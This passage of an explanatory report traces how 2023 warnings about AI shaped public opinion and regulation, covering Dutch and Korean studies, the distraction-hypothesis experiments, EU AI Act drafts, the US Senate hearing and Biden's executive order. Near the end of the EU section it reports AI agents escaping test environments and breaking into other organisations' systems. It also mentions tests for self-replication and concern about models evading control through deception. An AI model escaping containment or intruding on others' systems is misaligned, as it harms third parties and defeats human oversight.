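where *i* stands for each outlet, with print and online editions counted separately. Someone who read one newspaper six days a week and a website on two days, when the newspaper had run 30 articles and the website 10, would score 6 × 30 + 2 × 10 = 200 before the logarithm and 5.3 after it. The logarithm keeps a few very heavy readers from dominating the results. For the effect of tone, the researchers also weighted each outlet by how positively, neutrally or negatively its sentences described ChatGPT.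 A language model rated the sentences, and it agreed well with a human reader on a sample of 100.

More news exposure made people more likely to learn that ChatGPT existed. Among those who had not heard of it by one survey, the model predicted that 45% of people with fairly low exposure would hear of it by the next, compared with 54% of people with fairly high exposure. Exposure had no detectable effect on opinions. People whose usual outlets were more negative about ChatGPT did not become more likely to think it would make society worse, and stronger language in the news did not make people expect a larger effect on society.

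Dubèl and colleagues found no clear sign of a moral panic among the public or in the Dutch press, where coverage did not grow more negative. They reported that people's views became slightly more positive and that they came to expect a smaller effect on society, although the averages at each survey show a less consistent pattern.

| Average answer | January–February | March–April | July–August | September–October |
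|---|---|---|---|---|
| Had heard of ChatGPT | 56% | 73% | 84% | 88% |
| ChatGPT's effect on society (1 = none, 7 = large) | 4.83 | 5.17 | 5.09 | 5.11 |
| ChatGPT will make society (1 = worse, 7 = better) | 3.58 | 3.32 | 3.54 | 3.59 |

Dutch opinion became more negative in the spring, when GPT-4 and the pause letter came out, but had recovered by the autumn, so it hardly changed over the whole period. The researchers' model found an improvement that starts from the low point in spring, because it compares each person's answer with their previous one and the first answers have no earlier ones to compare with.

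Part of the dip may come from people who had only just heard of ChatGPT, because the researchers asked these questions only of people who knew of it. But if everyone else's views had stayed the same, the newcomers would have had to average about 2.5 to produce the whole fall, much lower than any average in the table. Some people probably became more worried for a few months, which would be a small version of the short-lived concern that the theory predicts. It never came near a panic, since even in spring the average answer was less than a point below the neutral 4.

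The study can't rule out that news of the warnings caused this dip, because its method relies on differences between people who followed different outlets. If every outlet reported the pause letter, and people also heard about it from television, friends and colleagues, heavy and light readers could have become equally worried, and the researchers would have found no effect of exposure. They also measured reading habits only once and had to assume that regular readers saw the articles about ChatGPT. They point out that past panics often concerned children, who were not yet using chatbots much in 2023, so a panic could still come.

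The Dutch study found milder worry than the American polls, though its question was about ChatGPT's effect on society, not feelings towards AI in general. Evidence from South Korea also suggests that the public doesn't simply adopt the press's concerns. Kim and Jung (2025), in *How Generative AI Went From Innovation to Risk*, sorted 56,468 news articles and 68,393 readers' comments from January 2023 to June 2024 by topic. The largest news topics were about business, such as cloud computing, chipmakers and share prices. The comments were mostly negative and often about other subjects, including cryptocurrency losses, video game regulation and fake news. Kim and Jung concluded that the media amplified the risks of generative AI but had limited influence on the public. They sampled only the ten most-liked comments on each article, so the comments reflect a vocal and popular minority.

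### Did extinction headlines crowd out other fears?

The warnings could have changed what people feared, even if they did not make people much more afraid overall. This worry was behind the distraction hypothesis, which *Nature*'s editors and critics of the pause letter had put forward in 2023. Fabrizio Gilardi, who had called for research on the effects of AI narratives, tested the hypothesis with Emma Hoes, a colleague at the University of Zurich. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments with 10,800 people in total.

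Hoes and Gilardi recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and another 4,800 Americans in June. In each experiment, they randomly assigned participants to one of four groups. Three groups each read five headlines with short introductions, about either existential risk, immediate harms or AI's benefits. The fourth group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that they would differ in topic but not in style.

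Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits in up to three ways:

- **Capability:** how likely it was that AI would cause, or be capable of causing, the outcome.
- **Likelihood:** how likely the outcome was within the next ten years.
- **Impact:** how significant the outcome would be if it happened.

In the first experiment, Hoes and Gilardi asked only about capability. They realised that this question mixed up how likely an outcome was with how much it would matter, so in the second they asked about likelihood and impact separately. In the third they asked about capability, likelihood and impact.

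The table shows how the extinction headlines changed people's ratings. The figure in brackets is a p-value, which indicates how easily chance alone could have produced the result. Researchers usually look for one below 0.05. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 predictions in advance. Even if the headlines had no effect, 69 tests would produce three or four results below 0.05 on average, so they adjusted the p-values for the number of tests.

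| What people rated | Scale | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | 1–5 | +0.28 (under 0.01) | – | +0.25 (0.01) |
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | 1–10 | – | – | +0.31 (0.25) |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms | 1–5 | +0.18 (under 0.01) | – | +0.12 (0.22) |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms | 1–10 | – | – | +0.14 (0.56) |
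| Likelihood of immediate harms | 1–10 | – | +0.36 (0.37) | +0.07 (0.71) |
| Impact of immediate harms | 1–10 | – | −0.42 (0.051) | +0.11 (0.67) |

Extinction headlines made people somewhat more inclined to believe that AI could cause a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They don't appear to have distracted people from immediate harms. Six of the seven results in the last four rows are increases, though only one is clearly distinguishable from chance. Whichever headlines they had read, participants also thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to cause them.

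The exception is the result for impact in Study 2. People who had read about extinction thought immediate harms would matter less, by 0.42 points out of ten. This result was clearly significant before the adjustment but narrowly missed the usual 0.05 threshold after it, with a p-value of 0.051. Study 3, the largest experiment, gives a better reason to doubt the result than that narrow miss does, because it found a small increase instead. The p-value Hoes and Gilardi report for that increase implies a margin of error of roughly 0.3 points either way, which is hard to reconcile with a fall of 0.42 points, though a fall of 0.1 or so remains possible.

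The two experiments differed, however. Half the people in Study 2 were British. Each participant in that study rated one statement of each kind, while participants in Study 3 rated all of them.

Participants rated the impact of existential catastrophes about the same as that of immediate harms. They probably gave a high score to anything that sounded serious, rather than believing that the end of humanity was no more significant than biased software or false news. If so, the fall in impact ratings in Study 2 and the lack of one in Study 3 are weak evidence of people's priorities, and the ratings of capability and likelihood are better evidence.

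These experiments are the best direct test of the distraction hypothesis for individual opinion, but they provide much less evidence about the effect of a year of news. Each participant read five headlines once, and people who take online surveys for money may be unusually familiar with technology. All participants, including the group that read no headlines, had also lived through 2023, so the warnings may already have diverted some people's attention before the experiment.

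Asking people about bias or job losses also reminds them of these problems. Someone might rate discrimination by hiring software as a serious danger when a researcher mentions it but otherwise never think about it. A more direct test of whether news of the warnings distracts people from these problems would be to ask readers, some weeks later, which dangers of AI come to mind.

### Editors, funders and lawmakers

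Most critics who complained that the warnings distracted from present harms were thinking of institutions at least as much as of newspaper readers. Editors have limited front-page space, foundations limited money, and parliaments limited time, so they could neglect those harms even if every voter remained worried about them. Experiments on headlines would not detect this neglect.

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, set out the critics' case as a formal argument. Its main premise is that talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they argue for self-regulation, lets companies steer public discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to write laws for AI that doesn't exist yet. A second premise is that these effects distract from real harms today. For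 each effect, Swoboda and colleagues asked whether it had happened, whether talk of existential risk had caused it, and whether it would take attention away from anything else.

They found the argument's causal claims the weakest. Investment in generative AI rose nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but ChatGPT's success is a simpler explanation than fear of extinction. Executives have been prominent in policy debates in many industries, and tobacco and energy companies usually played down the dangers of their products. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes but vetoed SB 1047, the bill on catastrophic risk.

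Swoboda and colleagues concluded that the claims of distraction were "largely unsupported". One of them, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter, so not all of them were neutral. Their reasoning is mostly sound, but it shows a lack of evidence for distraction more than evidence against it. Newsom's decisions show that a politician can act on present harms while others talk about extinction, but not whether he or anyone else would have done more without that talk.

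Swoboda and colleagues also cite search and funding data that support the same conclusion. Google searches for "AI ethics" and "algorithmic bias" increased after the spring of 2023. The Ford Foundation gave the Distributed AI Research Institute $1 million over three years in 2021, and $1.1 million over two years in August 2023. Ford's support for the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against bias in AI, went from $570,000 over five years to $1.33 million over three. In November 2023, ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work on the present effects of AI.

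Foundations can take many months to approve a grant, so they may have planned some of these before the warnings. Interest in all areas of AI was also growing, which is a larger difficulty. If total funding triples and funding for work on present harms doubles, the organisations doing that work have more money, but their share has fallen by a third. Whether that counts as distraction depends on whether one thinks they were entitled to the same share. The grants rule out the most alarming version of the claim, that these organisations lost money, but don't show how much they might otherwise have gained.

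Swoboda and colleagues accept that some trade-offs are real. For example, people worried about biased output may want developers to clean up their training data, while people worried about losing control of AI may think cleaner data does nothing to prevent that. Other measures, such as outside audits, could serve both groups. Competition for attention is hardest to avoid when time is fixed, as it was at the two-day summit at Bletchley Park.

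## How general-purpose AI entered European law

The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021, 19 months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The proposal had no rules for general-purpose AI. The Council, where national governments meet, and the elected European Parliament each had to settle a position before negotiating a final text. They reached a deal on 8 December 2023, and the final law has a chapter of rules for general-purpose AI.

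A common explanation is that ChatGPT caught lawmakers unprepared. Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024), in *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act*, write that its popularity "surprised" them. Uuk (2026), in *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters*, replies that lawmakers already knew about the gap and that ChatGPT made it "politically impossible to ignore". Uuk has a stake in the answer because he helped to shape these provisions and his employer, the Future of Life Institute, lobbied on them. The successive drafts are better evidence of what lawmakers knew and when.

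### A law about uses

The Commission sorted AI by its use. It proposed to ban a few uses, impose strict duties on "high-risk" ones such as screening job applicants, require transparency about some others, and impose no duties on the rest, such as spam filtering. The Commission expected high-risk uses to make up 5% to 15% of all AI applications, according to *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, an analysis of the December 2023 deal.

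A system's risk level and the duties attached to it depended on the system's "intended purpose". The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022), the version that governments later agreed, required the provider of a high-risk system to look for risks "in view of the intended purpose" and test the system against thresholds suited to that purpose. A company that sells software for marking school exams can do this, because it can decide how many wrong grades are too many. GPT-4 could mark, write or sit the exam, and no single error rate suits all three uses. A regulator could not tell which risk level such a model belonged to and, even after calling it high-risk, would not have known what its maker should test.

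The Commission had assumed that whoever built a finished product would get the necessary information from suppliers. A company that supplied a pre-trained model only had to cooperate "as appropriate". According to *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, the Commission mostly had narrow models in mind, such as those that classify images.

### The drafts before ChatGPT

According to Uuk, the Future of Life Institute and others pointed out the gap in a public consultation in August 2021. Taylor Wessing's *Will Disagreement Over Foundation Models Put the EU AI Act at Risk?* (Kohn and van Neerven, 2023) also dates the first calls for regulation to that month.

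Slovenia, which then held the Council presidency, responded on 29 November 2021, a year and a day before ChatGPT's release, by proposing to exempt general-purpose AI. Uuk describes the proposal as the earliest hint that such systems might need their own treatment. Open Future's *Slovenian presidency proposal to exclude GPAI from scope* (2021) quotes the presidency's explanation that they "should not be considered as having an intended purpose". Selling such a system would therefore trigger no duties for its maker, and a company that put it to a regulated use would take on all the duties itself.

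France reversed this when it held the presidency. Its draft of 13 May 2022, the Council of the EU's *Proposition de Règlement du Parlement européen et du Conseil établissant des règles* (2022), covered any general-purpose system that "may be used" for a high-risk purpose. The maker would have to manage risks, check its data, document the system, meet standards of accuracy and security, and help the companies that built on it. Because general-purpose systems have no single intended purpose, the maker would have to read any reference to "intended purpose" in these requirements as meaning the system's possible use as a high-risk system.

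That rule works in principle but is very demanding, because a model like GPT-4 could be used for high-risk tasks such as grading pupils, sorting job applications, assessing asylum claims and advising judges. The French draft also exempted makers from these duties if they excluded high-risk uses, in good faith, in their instructions. The AI Now Institute later attacked this exemption. The draft exempted small and medium-sized companies altogether.

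The Czech presidency finished the Council's version. It kept the exemption and most of the French definition, and extended the duties to the full set of high-risk requirements. It left the Commission to decide how those requirements would apply to general-purpose systems, in a separate act up to 18 months after the law took effect. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* explains that this avoided a clash between governments that increasingly disagreed.

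Ministers adopted the Council's position on 6 December 2022, six days after ChatGPT's release, but it was not a response to ChatGPT. Their ambassadors had unanimously approved the text on 18 November and sent it to the ministers without changes.

Industry was also already opposing the rules lawmakers were considering for general-purpose AI. *Comment on the Council's General Approach* (2022), by the German digital association Bitkom, repeats the association's 11 November objection that covering general-purpose AI "undermines the risk-based approach".

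### Italy's privacy regulator acts first

On 30 March 2023, when none of these drafts had legal force, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. It relied on the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law, which has applied since 2018.

The Garante objected that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting personal data on a large scale to train its models, and had not told people it was doing so. It also objected that ChatGPT gave false information about real people and that OpenAI did not check users' ages. Ten days earlier, a software fault had shown some users the titles of other people's conversations and exposed some subscribers' payment details. OpenAI then blocked ChatGPT in Italy.

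The service returned on 28 April. By then OpenAI had published more about how it used personal data, given Europeans a way to object to the use of their data in training, and asked Italian users to confirm their age. The Garante had also wanted people to be able to correct false statements about themselves. OpenAI replied that this was not yet technically possible and offered to delete such information instead.

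The Garante could move quickly because privacy law applies to almost any organisation that handles personal data, whatever its software is for. It did not have to decide what ChatGPT's purpose was, a question that had occupied the AI Act's drafters for more than a year. But it could act only on matters involving personal data, so it could not, for instance, have ordered OpenAI to test whether GPT-4 helped criminals write malicious code. The order came a day after newspapers reported the pause letter, but its grounds were present harms relating to privacy, accuracy and children.

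### Parliament turns to the model

Members of the European Parliament had been debating general-purpose AI since the summer of 2022, according to *Byte by byte*, an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying. ChatGPT intensified the debate. In March 2023 the two members in charge of the text, Brando Benifei and Dragoș Tudorache, proposed classing systems as high-risk if they could write complex texts without human oversight. Axel Voss, a conservative member, objected that this would make many harmless activities high-risk.

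Parliament then changed its approach and put duties on "foundation models" themselves, however they were used. Its definition covered models that learn from very large and varied collections of data, that others can adapt to many tasks, and whose makers "designed [them] for generality of output". Inside Privacy's *EU Parliament's AI Act Proposals Introduce New Obligations for Foundation Models* quotes this wording from the committee text of May 2023.

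Parliament adopted its position on 14 June by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions. Under its version, makers of all foundation models would have to identify the risks their models might pose to health, safety, basic rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law, and reduce them with the help of independent experts. Makers of models that generate content would also have to disclose that a machine had produced it, guard against illegal output and publish summaries of the copyrighted material used in training. The European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act*, its official summary of the vote, names ChatGPT as an example of the systems covered.

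### The breakdown and the deal

Negotiators from the Council, Parliament and Commission now had to combine the Council's rules for systems that someone might put to a high-risk use with Parliament's rules for models before anyone had built them into a system.

By autumn the negotiators were discussing tiers of duties. The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), a note dated 17 October, suggested extra duties for "very capable foundation models", whose abilities went beyond the state of the art and "may not yet be fully understood". The drafters acknowledged that nobody had good tools for measuring those abilities, so they proposed using the computing power used in training as a stand-in. They also suggested tests by approved outsiders. At a meeting on 24 October, the negotiators seemed close to agreement.

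The talks broke down on 9 or 10 November (accounts differ) at a technical meeting where France, Germany and Italy opposed any binding rules for foundation models and proposed a code of conduct instead. Parliament's representatives reportedly left two hours early because there was nothing more to discuss. Kohn and van Neerven attribute the governments' change of mind to pressure from national AI companies, chiefly Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany, which feared falling further behind their American and Chinese rivals.

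France's position is striking because its own presidency had drafted the first duties for makers 18 months earlier. That draft may never have been what the French government wanted most, since a presidency has to broker a compromise. France also had more to protect by late 2023. Mistral, founded that May and advised by the former French digital minister Cédric O, had raised €105 million within four weeks. Mistral had 18 employees, though, and the French draft of 2022 would have exempted companies that small.

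On 19 November the Commission proposed a compromise that replaced the term "foundation model" with "general-purpose AI model", kept the tiers and weakened the duties. By 28 November the Spanish presidency had a fuller version, in another note headed *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023). Two days before the deal, the *Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems* (2023) exempted most openly licensed models from most of the rules. Gstrein and colleagues mention rumours that this exemption was partly a favour to European companies such as Mistral. The final negotiating session lasted about 36 hours.

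### Did ChatGPT catch lawmakers out?

The dates support Uuk on who knew what. Two presidencies had proposed opposite solutions before ChatGPT existed, and all the governments had agreed on a third. Gstrein and colleagues can still be right that ChatGPT's popularity surprised lawmakers, who could have known that this type of product posed a problem without expecting 100 million people to use it within two months.

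Uuk's account is less convincing as a story of steady adaptation. The first solution was an exemption, and makers could have avoided the duties in the next two by rewriting their instructions. Drafts written after ChatGPT's release introduced duties on models regardless of their use, a stricter tier for the most capable models, and a European office to enforce the rules. Parliament might have proposed these measures anyway, since it had already started to debate the subject. But if it had finished at the same time as the Council, the Act would probably have contained only a vague promise of later rules.

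### What the companies asked for

Corporate Europe Observatory counted the meetings about AI that members of Parliament registered in 2023, up to mid-October. Of 277 meetings, 185 were with companies and trade associations, and only about one in ten was with civil society groups. The busiest month was March, when Benifei and Tudorache made their proposal. Senior Commission officials held 97 meetings on AI that year: 84 with industry, 12 with civil society and one with academics.

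These figures show access, which may not have led to influence. Parliament did drop the idea of treating all text-writing systems as high-risk after the March meetings, but Voss's objection was reasonable regardless of who else made it. Corporate Europe Observatory also published its findings before the December deal, while it still seemed possible that there would be no binding rules at all. Comparing the companies' requests with the final law gives a more mixed picture.

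| Request in 2023 | Final law |
|---|---|
| Google: no separate tier for the most advanced models | There is one |
| Microsoft: duties only for the most capable models | Lighter duties apply to the others |
| Google, Microsoft and Meta: no disclosure of copyrighted training material | Makers must publish a summary of what they trained on |
| Microsoft: transparency rules only for images, audio and video | The duty to mark artificial content also covers text |
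| Microsoft: no references to independent experts | Makers may evaluate their own models |

The companies' biggest gain, which the table omits, was a narrower duty to reduce foreseeable risks. Parliament had wanted this duty to apply to the makers of all foundation models, but the final law applies it only to the makers of top-tier models. The European start-ups also gained from the exemption for open models.

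Google argued that regulating advanced models was like inspecting how a factory builds a car instead of running crash tests. Crash tests work because everybody drives cars on roads, so the comparison assumes that regulators also know what an AI model is for.

Campaigners also lobbied. The Future of Life Institute had asked since 2021 for the law to cover general-purpose models. The law now does, but it does not include the compulsory outside assessments the institute wanted.

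### One model under seven texts

GPT-4 would have had a different legal position under almost every draft.

| Text | What it covers | Consequence for GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Commission, April 2021 | No definition | No duties for the model as such |
| Slovenian draft, November 2021 | Systems "able to perform generally applicable functions" | Exempt |
| French draft, May 2022, and Council, December 2022 | Systems "intended by the provider to perform generally applicable functions" | High-risk duties, unless OpenAI excluded all high-risk uses in good faith |
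| Parliament, June 2023 | Models "designed for generality of output" | Duties to reduce risks, plus those for generated content |
| Spanish presidency, November 2023 | Models able to perform many tasks competently; top tier presumed above 10²⁶ operations | Basic duties; probably below the computing threshold |
| Final law | Models "capable of competently performing a wide range of distinct tasks"; top tier presumed above 10²⁵ operations | Basic duties, and probably those of the top tier |

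Slovenia's definition depended on what a system was able to do, France's and the Council's on what its maker intended, and Parliament's on what the maker had designed it for. The final law returns to what the system can do. Suppose a company trains a model to translate and customers discover that it also writes software and answers legal questions. The company could have escaped the Council's definition by arguing that it never intended these uses, but its intentions are irrelevant under the final law. This suits large language models better, because their makers often discover what the models can do only after training them.

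The entries on GPT-4's computing power are uncertain because OpenAI has never published the figure. A widely used estimate from the research group Epoch AI is about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. That is twice the final threshold and a fifth of the one in the November draft, which was also the figure in that autumn's American executive order. By that estimate, negotiators lowered the threshold from above GPT-4's level to below it in under two weeks. GPT-4 might have reached the top tier even under the November draft, because a model with at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU could also qualify.

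### The two tiers

Makers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation for regulators, give companies that build on their models the information they need, have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training material. Makers of free and open-source models only have to do the last two. If a model poses "systemic risk", its maker, open or closed, must also evaluate it, try to provoke unwanted behaviour (adversarial testing), assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattack.

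The law defines systemic risk as large-scale risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose AI models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It covers effects on public health, safety, security, fundamental rights and "society as a whole" that can spread through the many products built on one model. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* asks whether this definition leaves out familiar problems in smaller models. If half of Europe's employers used a modest model that was biased against older applicants, the harm would be enormous, but it would not come from any advanced ability.

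The law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, which are single calculations such as one multiplication. A rough way to estimate the total is

$$C = n \times r \times t$$

where *n* is the number of chips, *r* is the number of operations each one actually performs per second and *t* is the training time in seconds. For example, 10,000 chips that each perform 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second for 90 days (about 7.8 million seconds) would perform about 3.1 × 10²⁵. The maker of that model would have to notify the Commission. GPT-3, from 2020, used about a thirtieth of the threshold.

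Exceeding the threshold only creates a presumption of systemic risk. A maker can argue that its model poses no such risk, and the Commission can place a model below the threshold in the top tier on other grounds, such as how many people use it. Gstrein and colleagues find it odd that the law combines loose language about capabilities with a figure that "seems overly precise". As training methods improve, the figure will also miss a growing number of capable models. It could also keep older models in the top tier after they have been surpassed. GPT-4 was one of the most advanced models of 2023 and is far from that now, but the amount of computation used to train it hasn't changed. The Commission can adjust the threshold to deal with both problems.

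### Which fears reached the law

Most of the duties resemble demands that somebody made in 2023, though resemblance doesn't prove influence.

| Duty or exemption | Closest argument of 2023 |
|---|---|
| Documentation, and information for companies that build on the model | Critics of present harms, who wanted makers to answer for faults that others inherit |
| Copyright policy and summary of training material | The same critics, who complained of "mass theft of data" |
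| Marking of artificial content | Both those critics and the pause letter |
| Evaluation and adversarial testing of the most capable models | The pause letter, though it wanted outside auditors |
| Incident reports and cybersecurity | People worried about loss of control or misuse |
| Lighter rules for open models | Opponents of limits on powerful models |

People who stressed present harms therefore had the most influence on the law's basic tier, while people who feared losing control of AI had more influence on its top tier. Some direct evidence supports the second link. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* traces the computing threshold to work by specialists in AI governance, including a prominent July 2023 paper that suggested 10²⁶ operations as a sign of dangerous abilities. Recital 110, an explanatory passage in the Act, also lists models that copy themselves among the possible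 systemic risks, and it mentions bias and disinformation as well. The Alignment Research Center had tested GPT-4 for the ability to copy itself.

In the draft of 28 November, the definition of systemic risk for the top tier mentioned national security, public policy and public health, but not fundamental rights. The final version included them again.

These duties barely address the economists' concerns, and none deals with lost jobs or wages. Economic arguments did affect the negotiations in November 2023, but they were arguments for regulating European companies less.

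### Enforcement

The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. Makers could use that time to sign a voluntary code of practice that explains how to meet the duties. France, Germany and Italy had wanted a code instead of binding duties. Nearly a thousand participants helped to draft the code, which the Commission published in July 2025. Signing gives a company a recognised way to show that it complies. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed, Meta refused, and Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

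Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate models itself, order changes and take a model off the market. It works through its AI Office, which had more than 125 staff in July 2026. The Commission can fine a maker up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. Companies have until August 2027 to make older models comply with the rules, including GPT-4 if it is still on the market.

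Bloomberg reported on 4 December 2026, via Reuters, that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents had escaped test environments and broken into other organisations' systems. By mid-October, the Commission had reportedly asked both companies how they contain and test their models, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026).

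The companies may have a defence because the Act's definitions exclude a general-purpose model while its maker uses it only for research, development or prototyping before release. The Next Web reports that some lawyers think the Act therefore does not cover such tests. The defence could depend largely on whether each model was already on sale when it broke out. The drafters wrote the exemption to protect work inside the laboratory, but these models had reached other organisations' computers.

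## How the warnings shaped policy in the United States and Britain

When ChatGPT came out, neither the United States nor Britain was negotiating anything like the AI Act. Politicians there had no old draft to adapt, so the influence of the 2023 arguments is easier to look for. An official's statement that a warning prompted them to act is good evidence. Matching wording is weaker evidence, because two people may have borrowed from the same source. Timing is also weaker, because a policy that followed a warning by a few weeks may have been in preparation for months.

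### The Senate hearing

On 16 May 2023, Senator Richard Blumenthal opened a hearing on AI with a recording in which a software clone of his voice read words written by ChatGPT. The witnesses were Sam Altman of OpenAI, Christina Montgomery of IBM and Gary Marcus, who had signed the pause letter. According to Hendrix's *Transcript* (2023), Josh Hawley, the subcommittee's senior Republican, said they couldn't have held the hearing a year earlier because the technology "had not burst into public consciousness". Blumenthal, Dick Durbin and Chris Coons all said that Congress had failed to deal with social media in time and should not repeat the mistake.

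Most of the senators' questions were about present harms. Amy Klobuchar had asked ChatGPT for a tweet about queues at a polling station in Minnesota, and the tweet directed voters to a made-up address. Marsha Blackburn asked how musicians such as Garth Brooks would be paid when a model imitated them. Others asked about voter manipulation, privacy, and whether a person harmed by a model could sue its maker.

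Blumenthal's "biggest nightmare" was the loss of jobs. He quoted Altman's earlier remark that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, then suggested that Altman might have had jobs in mind. Altman answered about jobs. When Marcus pointed out that Altman had not named his worst fear, Altman said it was that the industry would "cause significant harm to the world". He did not mention extinction, but two weeks later he signed the Statement on AI Risk.

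Senator John Kennedy asked each witness for two or three specific reforms. Altman proposed a new agency that would license work on AI "above a certain scale of capabilities" and could withdraw the licence. Before release, models would have to pass tests for dangerous abilities, such as copying themselves, and independent experts would audit the results. When Jon Ossoff asked which models would need a licence, Altman said that a threshold based on computing power would be easiest, but that he would prefer one based on what models could do, such as manipulate people's beliefs or help create new biological agents.

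Altman told Mazie Hirono that the licences were meant for systems closer to artificial general intelligence, not for the models available then. His plan would therefore not have covered OpenAI's existing products. Montgomery opposed a new agency and wanted rules for particular uses of AI. Hirono doubted that this would work, since the same tool could write a joke or help someone commit election fraud. European lawmakers had faced the same difficulty with GPT-4.

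The law firm Pillsbury lists Durbin, Lindsey Graham, Peter Welch and Cory Booker among the senators who supported a federal AI agency. In September, Blumenthal and Hawley published a framework for a law requiring developers of "sophisticated general-purpose" models, such as GPT-4, to register with an independent licensing body. They had heard Altman propose licences four months earlier, which probably influenced them, but their framework went further than his proposal. Congress did not enact the framework.

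### The companies' promises

On 21 July, President Biden announced voluntary commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The full text is in OpenAI's *Moving AI governance forward*. The companies promised to test new models before release, guard them against theft, publish their limitations and help people recognise images and sound made by AI. They also promised research on bias and privacy.

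The list of dangers to test for included biological weapons, cyberattacks and discrimination, as well as models' capacity to "self-replicate". This last item is the easiest to trace through the wording of American policy. The Alignment Research Center, a small non-profit, tested GPT-4 for it before the model's launch in March. Altman recommended such tests to the Senate in May, seven companies promised them in July, and in October a presidential order from Biden required companies to report the results. The similar wording doesn't show who persuaded whom.

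The White House had also listened to people with other concerns. Its fact sheet, preserved in AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), lists a meeting with four chief executives in May and another with civil rights, labour and consumer leaders in July. The fact sheet also announced a forthcoming executive order, so Biden's officials had been working on it for at least three months before he signed it.

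Ee and O'Brien, in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, identified gaps in the companies' promises. The companies had not said how test results would affect whether they released a model, or when they would let outsiders download one. Their promise to label AI content did not cover text, which was what ChatGPT produced.

### The executive order

Biden signed Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023), on 30 October 2023. Parts of it address nearly every concern about AI raised that year.

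| Part of the order | What Biden required | Closest concern of 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Section 4 | Companies to report on the largest models and their safety tests | Loss of control and misuse |
| Section 5 | Agencies to promote competition and support small AI businesses | Concentration of power, and hopes for growth |
| Section 6 | Reports on AI's effect on jobs and on help for displaced workers, and guidance for employers | The economists' questions about work |
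| Section 7 | Closer coordination on civil rights law, and a report on AI in criminal justice | Discrimination |
| Section 9 | Agencies to reduce risks to privacy | Misuse of personal data |

Of these, only section 4 put new duties directly on AI developers. On jobs, discrimination and privacy, Biden mostly told government agencies to write reports, hold meetings and issue guidance. This was partly because a president can't use an executive order to create a new right to compensation, which requires Congress. It was also because American law already forbade employers to discriminate, with or without AI.

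Biden based the reporting duties on the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that gives presidents some power over industry for national defence. Companies had to tell the government about any plans to train a "dual-use foundation model", how they protected it and how it performed in safety tests. They didn't need permission to train or release it, so the duties were much weaker than the licensing Altman had proposed.

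The order defined such a model partly by its size and breadth, and partly by its ability to do something seriously dangerous. Its examples were helping non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, carrying out powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control "through means of deception or obfuscation", the last of which had been a specialist worry a year earlier.

Like the EU's law, the order used computing power as a proxy for these abilities. Until officials wrote a better rule, the duty applied to any model whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations, about five times the usual estimate for GPT-4. A company would need about 32,000 chips, each performing 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, to finish such training in 90 days. The threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10²³, for narrower models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA.

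Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report them. The threshold was a theoretical capacity of 10²⁰ operations a second. A cluster running at that speed could perform 10²⁶ operations in about twelve days.

In May, Altman had suggested both ways of defining the models, and in July a paper by AI governance specialists, including employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, had proposed the figure of 10²⁶. The wording and dates make it likely that the warnings of 2023 influenced section 4. They give much less reason to credit the warnings for section 7, in which Biden continued a policy he had begun earlier. The order cites his administration's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, which came out in October 2022, the month before ChatGPT.

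Bruce Reed, Biden's deputy chief of staff, told the Associated Press that watching a new *Mission: Impossible* film, in which the villain is a rogue AI, had also given Biden more to worry about.

### Britain's turn towards the frontier

On 29 March 2023, the day newspapers reported the pause letter, the British government published a white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023). Existing regulators would apply five principles, including fairness and transparency, to AI in their own fields. Ministers planned no new AI regulator and, at first, no new legislation.

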